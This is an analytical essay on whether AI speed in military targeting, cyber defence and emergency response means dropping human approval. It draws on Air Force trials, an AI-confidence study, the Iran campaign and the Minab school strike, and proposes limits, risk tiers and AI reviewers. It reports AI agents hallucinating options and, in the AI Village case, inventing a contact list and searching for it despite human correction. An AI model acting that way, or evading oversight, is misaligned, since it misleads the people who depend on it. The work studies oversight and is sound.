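The best-documented military comparisons of machine and human speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second sprint, in the summer of 2025, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff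 took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the machine's options were viable. A tool could, for example, pair an infrared weapon with a target under cloud. He expected to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check or adjust the options.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favorable account, reporting that the machines generated 30 times as many options as human teams, with similar accuracy. That ratio is hard to reconcile with ten options against three, and the two accounts may be counting different tools or different runs. The department also reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

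One officer would need 500 hours to check 6,000 solutions at five minutes each. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the vendors' systems ranked their recommendations, so she could check only the top option for each problem. She would then face 20 options an hour and have time to examine 12, or 60 percent. With the detection rate and the chance of acting in time from the example, she would stop 24 percent of the errors. The department mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. If that tool's top options were no better than the rest, six of the 20 would be bad, and she would stop one or two of them. She would also miss any better option that the software had ranked lower.

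In DASH 3, the Nellis comparison held that September, 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, says that the organisers watched for hallucinations (plausible inventions by the software) and saw none. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. The Space Force general had given weather as an example of what the earlier tools got wrong, so the higher score does not prove that the new tools had learned to deal with it.

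The conditions also favoured the software. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. They gave people and software about 20 pages of new material, allowed an hour and put the people under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data was classified, the operators also had to work with unfamiliar substitutes. The 48 percent therefore reflects how people performed under stress with unfamiliar material, conditions that would also be common in a war.

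Even if 97 percent of its options are viable, a fast tool can produce as many nonviable options per hour as slow people do. If staff finish one option every 19 minutes and 52 percent are nonviable, they produce about 1.6 nonviable options an hour. A tool running nonstop at one option a minute, with 3 percent nonviable, would produce 1.8, and the person checking it would have to find those among about 58 viable ones. A headquarters that asked the tool for only three options would benefit from its accuracy without this problem.

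Neither sprint's account reports how long people took to check the machine's options or how many bad ones they caught, and both figures are needed to estimate how much oversight remained. The Air Force collected workload and performance data in DASH 2, but its announcement gives no figures. For DASH 3, it published the best tool's score but not the others'. Ohlund noted that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into an executable plan, so saving 18 minutes on that step might shorten the whole process by much less than it suggests.

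The accounts describe the tools as algorithms and "microservices" (small programs that plug into a larger command system), and it is also unclear whether any of them were agent teams. The trials are good evidence that software can produce military options in seconds, but they provide no evidence about how well a team of agents criticises its own work or how well a person can oversee one.

In 2026 the Air Force began to combine the tools. MASH, a two-week experiment held in Las Vegas in May, used AI and automation services from the first three sprints. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* calls these services an "ensemble". This comes closer to a team, though programs that people run side by side are not a team unless they exchange work. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions, but the analysis was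 still under way in July. A further DASH exercise, reported in September, ran competing companies' applications through a government-owned "orchestrator". Judging by the description in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, this was a software interface that let the applications work in one test environment, not an agent that divided tasks among others.

MASH also involved a second approval. Air Force battle managers prepare information about possible space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out, according to *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), so their recommendations must wait for someone else to approve them. If nine recommendations arrived each hour and each of two approvers could handle 12, each stage would take 20 minutes on average, or 40 in total, however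 fast the software was.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

An officer who can check only a fifth of the recommendations should check those most likely to be wrong. If a ranking put half of all errors into the fifth she opened, she would stop 20 percent of all errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) at 60 recommendations an hour, instead of 8 percent. A good ranking can therefore help her as much as a large improvement in her ability to spot mistakes.

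In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can provide such a ranking by stating their own confidence. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind the Donovan assistant. They gave 16 AI systems 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and a confidence percentage. Verdicts above a chosen confidence level would stand, and a person would review the rest. The researchers used half of the cases to choose that level for each system and the other half to check whether the arrangement met a reliability target.

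Two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed quite different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, people would have had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. It was higher for a randomly chosen correct verdict than for a randomly chosen wrong one 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Neither figure is far above the 50 percent that guessing would give.

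It looks extravagant to review 30 percent of cases to move from 72.5 to 76 percent. In fact the combination did better than its target. The overall reliability is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

which for Sonnet 5 comes to about (0.704 × 0.84) + (0.296 × 0.90) = 0.86. The researchers had added a safety margin and required the result to hold up statistically on new cases, and both raised the amount of review. Of the 14 percent of cases that still went wrong, about 11 points were verdicts that nobody reviewed.

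A system's confidence can't help decide which cases a person should review if it barely varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across all 750 cases, and the only setting that met the target sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9 percent of cases, but its result was too close to the target to pass the statistical test.

At a target of 85 percent accuracy, every system would have needed people to review more than 90 percent of its cases. Much of that is because the researchers assumed that reviewed cases come out right 90 percent of the time and added a five-point margin to the target, which raised it to 90 percent too. This left almost no room for unreviewed cases. A workplace with better reviewers could accept more verdicts without review, while one with worse reviewers could not reach 85 percent.

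If the duty officer's recommendations behaved like these audits, one officer who checks 12 an hour could keep up with at most about 40 an hour from Sonnet 5 or 30 from GPT-5.4, and a sensible county would stay well below both limits. She would also have to perform as well as the assumed reviewer, who had no deadline or queue. If the agent were right on half of the cases that reached her, and she corrected half of its errors without changing any correct answers, 75 percent of the cases she reviewed would come out right. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that the Sonnet 5 arrangement would still meet the 76 percent target with reviewers who are right 67.7 percent of the time, but the GPT-5.4 arrangement needs reviewers who are right 80.5 percent of the time, so her accuracy would be high enough only for Sonnet 5.

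## Does speed require giving up human approval?

An officer who can check 12 recommendations an hour cannot keep up with 60. The county could hire more officers, ask the agents for fewer recommendations, or let orders go out without her approval. Some military writers and security specialists favour dropping approval for at least some decisions, and they argue from tempo:

1. Opponents or events move faster than a person can review a recommendation.
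2. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
3. Human approval is the step that limits speed.
4. Approval catches too few errors to justify the delay.
5. Therefore people should move from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it.

The first four claims must all be true of the same decision. People can easily make the mistake of combining evidence from different decisions, such as the speed of a missile, the delays of a headquarters and the careless reviews of a tired programmer, to draw a conclusion about a list of buildings to bomb.

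In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a national security website, one writer gives one of the clearest arguments that speed requires giving up human approval. The writer argues that AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but that a cycle with a person at the "decide" step still runs at human speed, so an opponent who removed the person would act many times faster. Until a few years ago nobody had to choose between speed and approval, because software could not carry out an attack or a defence from start to finish. The writer would keep people in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, considers lethal force a much harder question, and argues for removing human approval mainly in cyber defence.

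### Deadlines that attackers set

Cyber defenders have the best figures on how fast opponents move. When someone discloses a flaw in widely used software, defenders have to fix it before attackers write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The Zero Day Clock, run by a coalition of security researchers, tracks the mean time from disclosure to the first observed exploit. According to The Cipher Brief, that time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour before the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

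A two-minute approval takes up 0.14 percent of a day or 3 percent of an hour, but it does not fit into a minute. So at the speed the tracker reports for 2026, the approver is not what makes a defender late. An organisation that installs patches once a month will be too late with or without approval. Approval becomes the obstacle only if the projections come true, and they extend a trend drawn from a few milestones. The average also covers only exploited flaws, and the first exploit may hit someone else's network.

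A long queue of approvals is a more immediate problem than a single delay. According to the Cipher Brief article, Anthropic's security researchers reported in early 2026 that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. AI tools now draft patches too. If one person approved 500 patches at two minutes each, the last approval would come after 16 hours and 40 minutes.

Defenders have even less time once an intruder is inside the network. An agent that detects a laptop copying thousands of files can disconnect it in seconds, and if the alarm was false, somebody can reconnect it ten minutes later. This is the strongest case for putting people on the loop, because waiting does far more harm than a mistaken disconnection. Disconnecting a hospital's records server by mistake could do serious harm, although the command may look the same.

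Missile defence has the shortest deadlines and the worst mistakes. Hawley judged that the Air Force's 2003 rule requiring Patriot crews to ask before firing in effect took the system out of the fight. But firing faster helps only if the crew knows that something is coming. Dropping approval would not have saved the six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March 2026. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that they had been sheltering since seven that morning, until a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9:38. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. The Army's review found that no radar had detected it and no alarm had sounded. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* adds that a surviving officer had complained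 to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones.

Outside these fields, the claim that opponents move faster is mostly a prediction. The Cipher Brief article says that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of an army that has removed people from its planning.

### What a faster decision wins

In war, speed matters most against a target that will soon be gone. A commentator in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said an attacker who wants to kill a particular person probably has only a "finite window". Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs will have to work through the decision cycle.

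The fullest proposal for a faster headquarters comes from the think tank CSIS. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, argue that military staffs still have the shape they had under Napoleon and are now too big and too slow. They designed three replacements:

- In the **Networked Staff**, each section, such as intelligence or supply, keeps its function but shrinks and gets its own agent. People review what the agents conclude before it reaches the commander. Jensen and Strohmeyer note that this review keeps a person in the loop but "could slow data flows".
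- In the **Relational Staff**, several groups of agents each run a complete planning cycle in seconds, and the commander chooses among their competing plans. One group might plan to defend an area while another plans to strike first. The weak point is the commander, who needs enough experience to ask the groups the right questions.
- In the **Adaptive Staff**, a small human staff works through a planning agent. Other agents keep adjusting the plan as supplies, readiness and estimates of the enemy change, and the commander steers. Decisions stay with people.

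Jensen and Strohmeyer held three workshops with experienced officers and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assess the designs against three campaigns drawn from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. All three models rated the Adaptive Staff best. Their agreement is weak evidence because models tend to share errors. No unit had fought or trained with any of the designs. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, according to CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells the Donovan planning assistant. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but they are reasons to want a field test.

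Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't support removing human approval. Jensen wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that the best design "kept humans in the loop". He wants the time saved on slides and routine estimates to go into "what if" questions. He also favors smaller headquarters because Ukraine has shown how easily artillery and drones can find and destroy large ones, a reason that has little to do with fast decisions. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that relying on AI gives China more to attack, so officers must be ready to take control when networks fail. Officers who never make decisions themselves would be poorly prepared for that.

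The US military's strategy for 2026 also emphasises speed, but mainly the speed of putting AI into service. The Department of War (2026) set out its plan to accelerate American dominance in military AI in a memorandum of 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists an "AI-first" fighting force, seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to data and more computing power. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's slogan, "Speed wins; speed dominates", referred to how fast the department should deploy AI, and that he gave his AI office 30 days to define measures of this speed. A commander could receive a new tool every month and still approve every strike. However, faster deployment poses an indirect risk to oversight because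 it leaves less time to test how well people supervise the tool.

A planning tool that errs far less often than people can still produce as many bad options an hour because it works so much faster. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the same point about autonomy, which may be more precise than people but still produce deadly errors at scale because it makes more strikes possible.

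Between two armed opponents, one mistake can also lead to another. Suppose one country's software misreads a fault as an attack and disables a foreign network. The other country's software detects a real attack and retaliates. Within a minute, each side has evidence that the other attacked, and nobody has looked at the original fault. A two-minute approval at the first step would have given someone a chance to find it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that over-reliance on AI can lead to this kind of unintended escalation. She doesn't think having a person in the loop is enough to prevent it, and an approver who trusted the alarm would have made no difference here.

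### Two minutes out of sixty

How much time a side saves by dropping approval depends on how long everything else takes:

share of the cycle saved = approval time / length of the whole cycle

If a headquarters takes 60 minutes to go from first report to action, and two of those minutes are spent on approval, removing the approval saves about 3 percent of the time. If the whole cycle takes two and a half minutes, removing the same two-minute approval saves 80 percent.

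The two cases could be the same headquarters before and after it installs agents. Dropping the approver saves two minutes in either case. Approval looks like the problem after the agents are installed because those two minutes are then most of the cycle, but the agents have already removed 57.5 of the 59.5 minutes that automation could remove.

The remaining two minutes matter when decisions come in a rapid series and each one responds to the opponent's last move. The headquarters can act 24 times an hour with approval and 120 times without it. In a fight over a computer network, that fivefold difference could decide the outcome. Two minutes make no difference to a single decision with a deadline hours away. In the flood, the duty officer's 14 minutes of thought take up 10 percent of the 140 minutes between the jump in the gauge at 02:10 and the last bus leaving Eastbank. Without her approval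 step, the district would be empty at 04:16 instead of 04:30, both before the water arrives at 05:00.

Other steps often take longer than human approval. In a video about Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software that now handles much of US targeting, the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley said people previously did this work in "about eight or nine systems". Combining those systems saves time without reducing the role of the person who approves.

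### When a review costs more than it saves

Even a short delay is a waste if the person approving adds nothing. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approvers will add nothing in a high-intensity war. Their title refers to a scene in an American sitcom in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They hide the unwrapped ones in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

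Hill and Gerras expect officers who can't slow the flow of decisions to approve them in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote an Israeli officer who used a system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". On this view, the military should stop pretending that such a person is in control.

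Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it, so a reviewer can be useful without redoing the AI's work. The Cipher Brief article argues that there is little point in using the AI if the reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. But the duty officer, who could not have read every gauge, road report and bed count in six minutes, can ring the school in five.

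The thousand recommendations that the county's officers reviewed give a rough idea of when delay makes review do more harm than good. The officers stopped 14 of the 20 bad recommendations and mistakenly stopped 49 of the 980 good ones. Suppose waiting for approval also makes some good actions come too late, and that a late action is as bad as one stopped by mistake.

| Approved good actions that come too late | Good actions lost | Review pays if a bad action does more harm than a lost good one by a factor of |
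|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 142 | 10 |
| Half | 515 | 37 |
| All | 980 | 70 |

The top row applies to an evacuation with 44 minutes to spare, and review is easily worthwhile. One of the bottom rows may apply to a ballistic missile about to land. Few mistakes are 70 times as bad as letting the missile through, so the argument from tempo holds in that case.

The case for dropping approval is weaker if the machine is often wrong. Of Patriot's engagements in 2003, 18 percent were mistakes. If 180 of 1,000 recommendations were bad and the officers still caught 70 percent of those, they would stop 126. Even if review delayed every good action until it was too late, it would be worthwhile as long as a bad action did more than 6.5 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. So the case for dropping approval needs a measured error rate for the machine alone, under the conditions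 in which people will use it. The analogy and testimony in Hill and Gerras may explain how reviewers fail, but they can't show that the machine does better without review.

Kahn gives an example where people do have that evidence. US Navy pilots of the F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. They follow an instruction in the flight manual to "attempt to remain out of the loop" and monitor closely. But a catapult launch is the same task every time, and everyone knows within seconds whether it worked, whereas a commander who approves a target may not learn for weeks whether it was the right building.

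Moving the officer from in the loop to on the loop means the system acts, rather than waits, when she doesn't respond, but it gives her no more time to understand a recommendation. If people are too slow to approve recommendations, they can't be counted on to step in either. The move can still make sense if acting by mistake is less harmful than failing to act.

### Which decisions are short of time

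Military and network decisions differ greatly in who sets the deadline.

| Decision | Who sets the deadline | Would two minutes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a ballistic missile | The attacker | Often |
| Disconnecting an infected laptop | The intruder | Often, but the defender can reverse a mistake |
| Installing a patch | Attackers, over hours or days | Rarely for one patch, but a queue of hundreds adds up |
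| Striking a moving vehicle | The target | Sometimes |
| Striking a building | Usually the side planning the strike | Almost never |
| Choosing a campaign plan | Both sides, over hours or days | Almost never |

A building can become an urgent target if someone is firing from it. A commander may also want to hit many buildings at once for surprise. That determines when the strike happens, but people can still check the list of targets the week before.

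Some of the pressure to decide quickly comes from the software, not from an opponent. Another officer who used Lavender told reporters, in a remark Hill and Gerras also quote, "Because of the system, the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting." One person would need 200 hours to review them at 20 seconds each, and 3,000 hours at five minutes each. The army could have asked the system for fewer names or assigned more people to review them.

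Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, takes speed as seriously as anyone and still wants people in the loop for decisions that commit a force or could escalate a conflict. She would put them on the loop where tempo matters more, and give them a continuous influence on the machine's aims and thresholds as well. Authority would shift among these arrangements as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. This is more sensible than one rule for everything. It also asks people to know at each moment which arrangement applies, and the battalion officer whose order fired a Patriot at a US Navy F-18 had lost track of only two modes. (Commanders can also set some limits before the clock starts, which raises questions of its own.)

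### The campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that they struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Five minutes of human review per target would have taken 83 hours in total.

American officials have confirmed that AI helped to produce targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. The New York Times (2026) described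 a narrower role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published how far these overlap with the 1,000 targets that the attackers struck.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools turned work that used to take hours or days into seconds. He also said, in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If he is right on both points, the US military gained speed without giving up human approval, which counts against the claim that speed requires giving it up. But his statement does not show how carefully people checked the targets they approved. An academic who helps lead the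 Stop Killer Robots campaign asked in the Malay Mail (2026) how far people really review each listed target before they authorise it, and the Pentagon has not published an answer.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Other counts range from 156 to 175.

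The United States at first denied responsibility for the strike on the Iranian school, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that American forces had carried it out, as NPR confirmed (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

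People disagree about AI's part in the error. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI, and CIGI likewise called outdated intelligence the likely cause. Lawfare argued that the problem was the Pentagon's own targeting practice, whether or not it had used AI. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note got lost among systems that didn't share data. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old imagery and "over-reliance" on AI.

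These accounts may be compatible, since people could have relied too heavily on software that repeated a mistake in old data. Even Bloomberg's version doesn't establish that an AI system proposed the school as a target. The press accounts also describe a language model working inside a targeting platform, which is simpler than a team of agents, so they don't show how a critic or orchestrator agent would have handled the entry.

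The school was not an urgent target, whatever role AI played in the strike. It had been in the same place for years, and the attackers chose the day. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to the Washington Post reporting in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If they added 400 and each took half an hour to check, five analysts could have checked them all in a 40-hour week. A real check might need new images and take much longer, but the limit would still be the number of analysts rather than the time available. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and much more is feasible in several weeks than in two minutes. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) applies this duty to AI decision support.

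The strike doesn't support the case for human approval either. If Cooper's account holds for this target, a person approved it. That person needed the lost note or a recent photograph, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to look for one.

Congress has had difficulty finding out more. On 12 March, 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth, who had already said that the matter was under investigation, what part AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations", according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). On 16 September, witnesses told a hearing of the House's human rights commission on military AI that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*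 (2026). The five people listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, which alone could say how long its reviewers spend on a target.

In mid-October the full report on Minab was still unpublished. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff they meant to hold it until after the November elections, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the department to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

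The report may not settle how much the reviewers relied on software, because that depends on what the military recorded. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the department said it could not determine whether it had used AI in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If the military can't tell which targets came from software, it can't work out how many of the software's mistakes its people caught.

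## Setting limits beforehand, checking samples and using AI reviewers

The duty officer can examine 12 recommendations an hour, and on a bad night the agents send 60. The county must decide what happens to the other 48. It can limit what the agents may do, choose which recommendations reach her, have other AI systems check the rest, and inspect finished work the next day. People then make many of their judgements before or after the rush, when they have more time to think.

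### Limits set beforehand

Suppose the emergency manager and the duty officers spend an afternoon in the dry season writing limits for the agents. They might agree on these:

- Agents may never publish residents' addresses or cancel an order that a person has issued.
- Agents may read gauges, check road reports, count beds and send buses along 30 listed roads.
- Agents may move at most 12 buses without asking, and may send one officer at most nine recommendations an hour.
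- Agents must stop and ask if two gauges on the same river disagree by more than 20 centimetres, or if the newest reading is over half an hour old.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software checks the forbidden actions first, then the permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. Under this scheme, the county would not have had to predict the farm track at 03:40. The track is not one of the 30 listed roads, so the four buses would have waited for the officer. If the county had listed only closed roads, the buses would have gone without waiting.

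Pausing one step does not have to stop all the others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which steps depend on the paused one, continues with the rest, and checks the dependent steps against current data before releasing them. The agents could keep texting residents while the four buses waited, and the software would recheck the water level before letting the buses move.

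Budgets can limit the damage from mistakes that no rule describes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list over four days, for more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A rule that stopped any search after an hour would have saved most of that time, even if nobody had known the list was fake.

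Reid and colleagues also want the organisation to cap the overseer's workload at the most a reviewer can sustain. If the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The county then loses some of the speed it bought the agents for, and some good recommendations will arrive late.

There is little evidence on how effective written limits are. In the simulated workday, they did worse than one-by-one approval or review by an AI model, which is discouraging.

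### Control by design

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro makes a broader case for deciding in advance, arguing that control over military AI lies mainly in its design. In his example, soldiers know little except that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. They will kill civilians if they attack every white van and may miss the threat if they attack none, and no person or machine can remove both risks. Santoro thinks military doctrine, law and political leaders should settle how to balance these risks, because individual operators under time pressure will not do so consistently.

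The county faces the same trade-off when it decides how likely a flood must be before it evacuates. If p is the probability of a flood, H is the harm of leaving people in one and C is the harm of a needless evacuation, moving people does less expected harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

If officials judge a missed evacuation to be 19 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for evacuating is a probability of 1/20, or 5 percent. They can debate that ratio beforehand, and the software will apply it the same way at any hour. Without an agreed figure, an officer might evacuate at 5 percent one night and wait for 30 percent the next.

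Santoro still wants operators to watch the system for signs that it is failing as a whole, such as attacks that increasingly differ from the pattern its designers expected, but to leave individual decisions alone. The duty officer could watch how many districts the agents recommend evacuating each hour, though she would have the usual difficulty staying alert when little is happening.

The main objection to setting limits beforehand is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures. Reid and colleagues see the same difficulty in risk assessment, where someone has to approve a system whose activities are "not enumerable". Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until an assessor can describe what it will do, which also rules out many of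 its uses.

Santoro answers that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, there is no reason to expect one stressed operator to do better. He adds that if cues such as a van's route or timing are regular enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into the software.

This is a good answer for operators with "no more information than the system itself possesses", and Santoro limits his claim to them. But the duty officer can ring the school, and a driver can tell her that the track is under water. She can also refuse to go ahead because something looks odd, whereas software pauses only if someone has given it a condition for pausing. Even when designers could have built a cue into the system, they may not learn that it matters until after a flood. A badly chosen threshold also repeats the same mistake in every district. Santoro gives no measurements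 showing that a system balances the risks better than people do.

In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), people set the intent, parameters and engagement criteria, and machines gather information, interpret it and carry out orders within those limits. A person still makes the decision, because Murray, Annett and Giordano consider it unacceptable to give up human accountability for the use of force in exchange for speed. Santoro thinks people can still be held accountable without a person making the decision. Military justice already treats an honest mistake differently from negligence, and he would extend the distinction to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it.

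Keeping a person in charge of decisions helps the duty officer only if the agents also combine their 60 recommendations into fewer decisions, because otherwise she has the same queue as before.

### Sorting by risk

Not every recommendation deserves the same scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every step as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this becomes three levels: the agent acts and keeps a log, the agent notifies the user and allows a short time to cancel, or the agent waits for approval. For the flood team, the levels might look like this:

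| Action | Can someone undo it? | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read another gauge | Nothing to undo | Acts and logs it |
| Reserve beds at a second school | Yes, with a phone call | Acts and tells the officer |
| Hold buses on high ground | Yes, within minutes | Acts and tells the officer |
| Send buses down an unlisted road | Not once a bus is on it | Waits for approval |
| Order a district to evacuate | Only partly | Waits for approval |

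At the middle level, the officer is on the loop and has a set time to cancel an action before it takes effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests perhaps 30 seconds, which is long enough to cancel an obviously wrong message but too short for a check that takes five minutes. The county should therefore use this level only for actions it can also reverse later.

A reversible decision can become irreversible within minutes. The officer could have recalled the four buses at 03:40, but not after the first one reached the farm track at 03:48. The effects of waiting can also be irreversible, so for an evacuation order the software needs a second person to call if the officer does not answer.

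If people sort actions into levels by type, anyone can check the rules, but a rule about "sending a text" covers both a reminder to one driver and an order to 600 residents. An AI classifier can take the contents into account, though it will make its own mistakes. The agent that proposes an action is the worst choice for sorting it. The planning agent had failed to see that the farm track was dangerous, so it would probably have labelled the detour a minor change of route. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests that software could learn the levels from what a user usually approves, but it might then learn from approvals she gave because she was tired.

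Sorting mistakes cost something in both directions. Suppose 9 of the 60 recommendations each hour are risky and 51 are safe. A perfect sorter sends the officer nine an hour, and she clears each in 20 minutes on average. A sorter that is wrong 5 percent of the time lets 0.45 risky actions an hour go ahead without approval, or about one every two hours. It also sends her 2.55 safe ones. Her load rises to 8.55 + 2.55 = 11.1 an hour, and the average time to clear a recommendation becomes

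1 / (12 − 11.1) = 1.11 hours, or about 67 minutes

With a 16-minute intervention window, she would clear 21 percent of her cases in time instead of 55 percent. Most of that drop occurs because the safe cases use up spare time she needs for the risky ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reserves fresh approval for actions such as payments, deletions, outside messages and permission changes. It treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. It also criticises the usual prompt, "allow this action?", because it doesn't show people what authority they are granting. A better prompt for the duty officer would state that approving the detour lets the agent send any bus down any unlisted road until morning.

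### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer checks other agents' output before a person sees it, or instead of a person. In a tiered arrangement, a cheap model might read all 60 recommendations and pass the ones it finds no fault with. A stronger model with access to the gauges and bed counts would examine the rest and send the officer any it could not settle. She might receive eight cases an hour, each with a note on where the reviewers disagreed. AI reviewers do not tire during a shift, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

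The errors a reviewer can find depend largely on what it can check the work against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that a reviewer that sees only the code, without a separate statement of what the code should do, can only check the code against itself. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only the bus timetable can find two buses booked for one driver, but it cannot discover that some care-home residents need ambulances.

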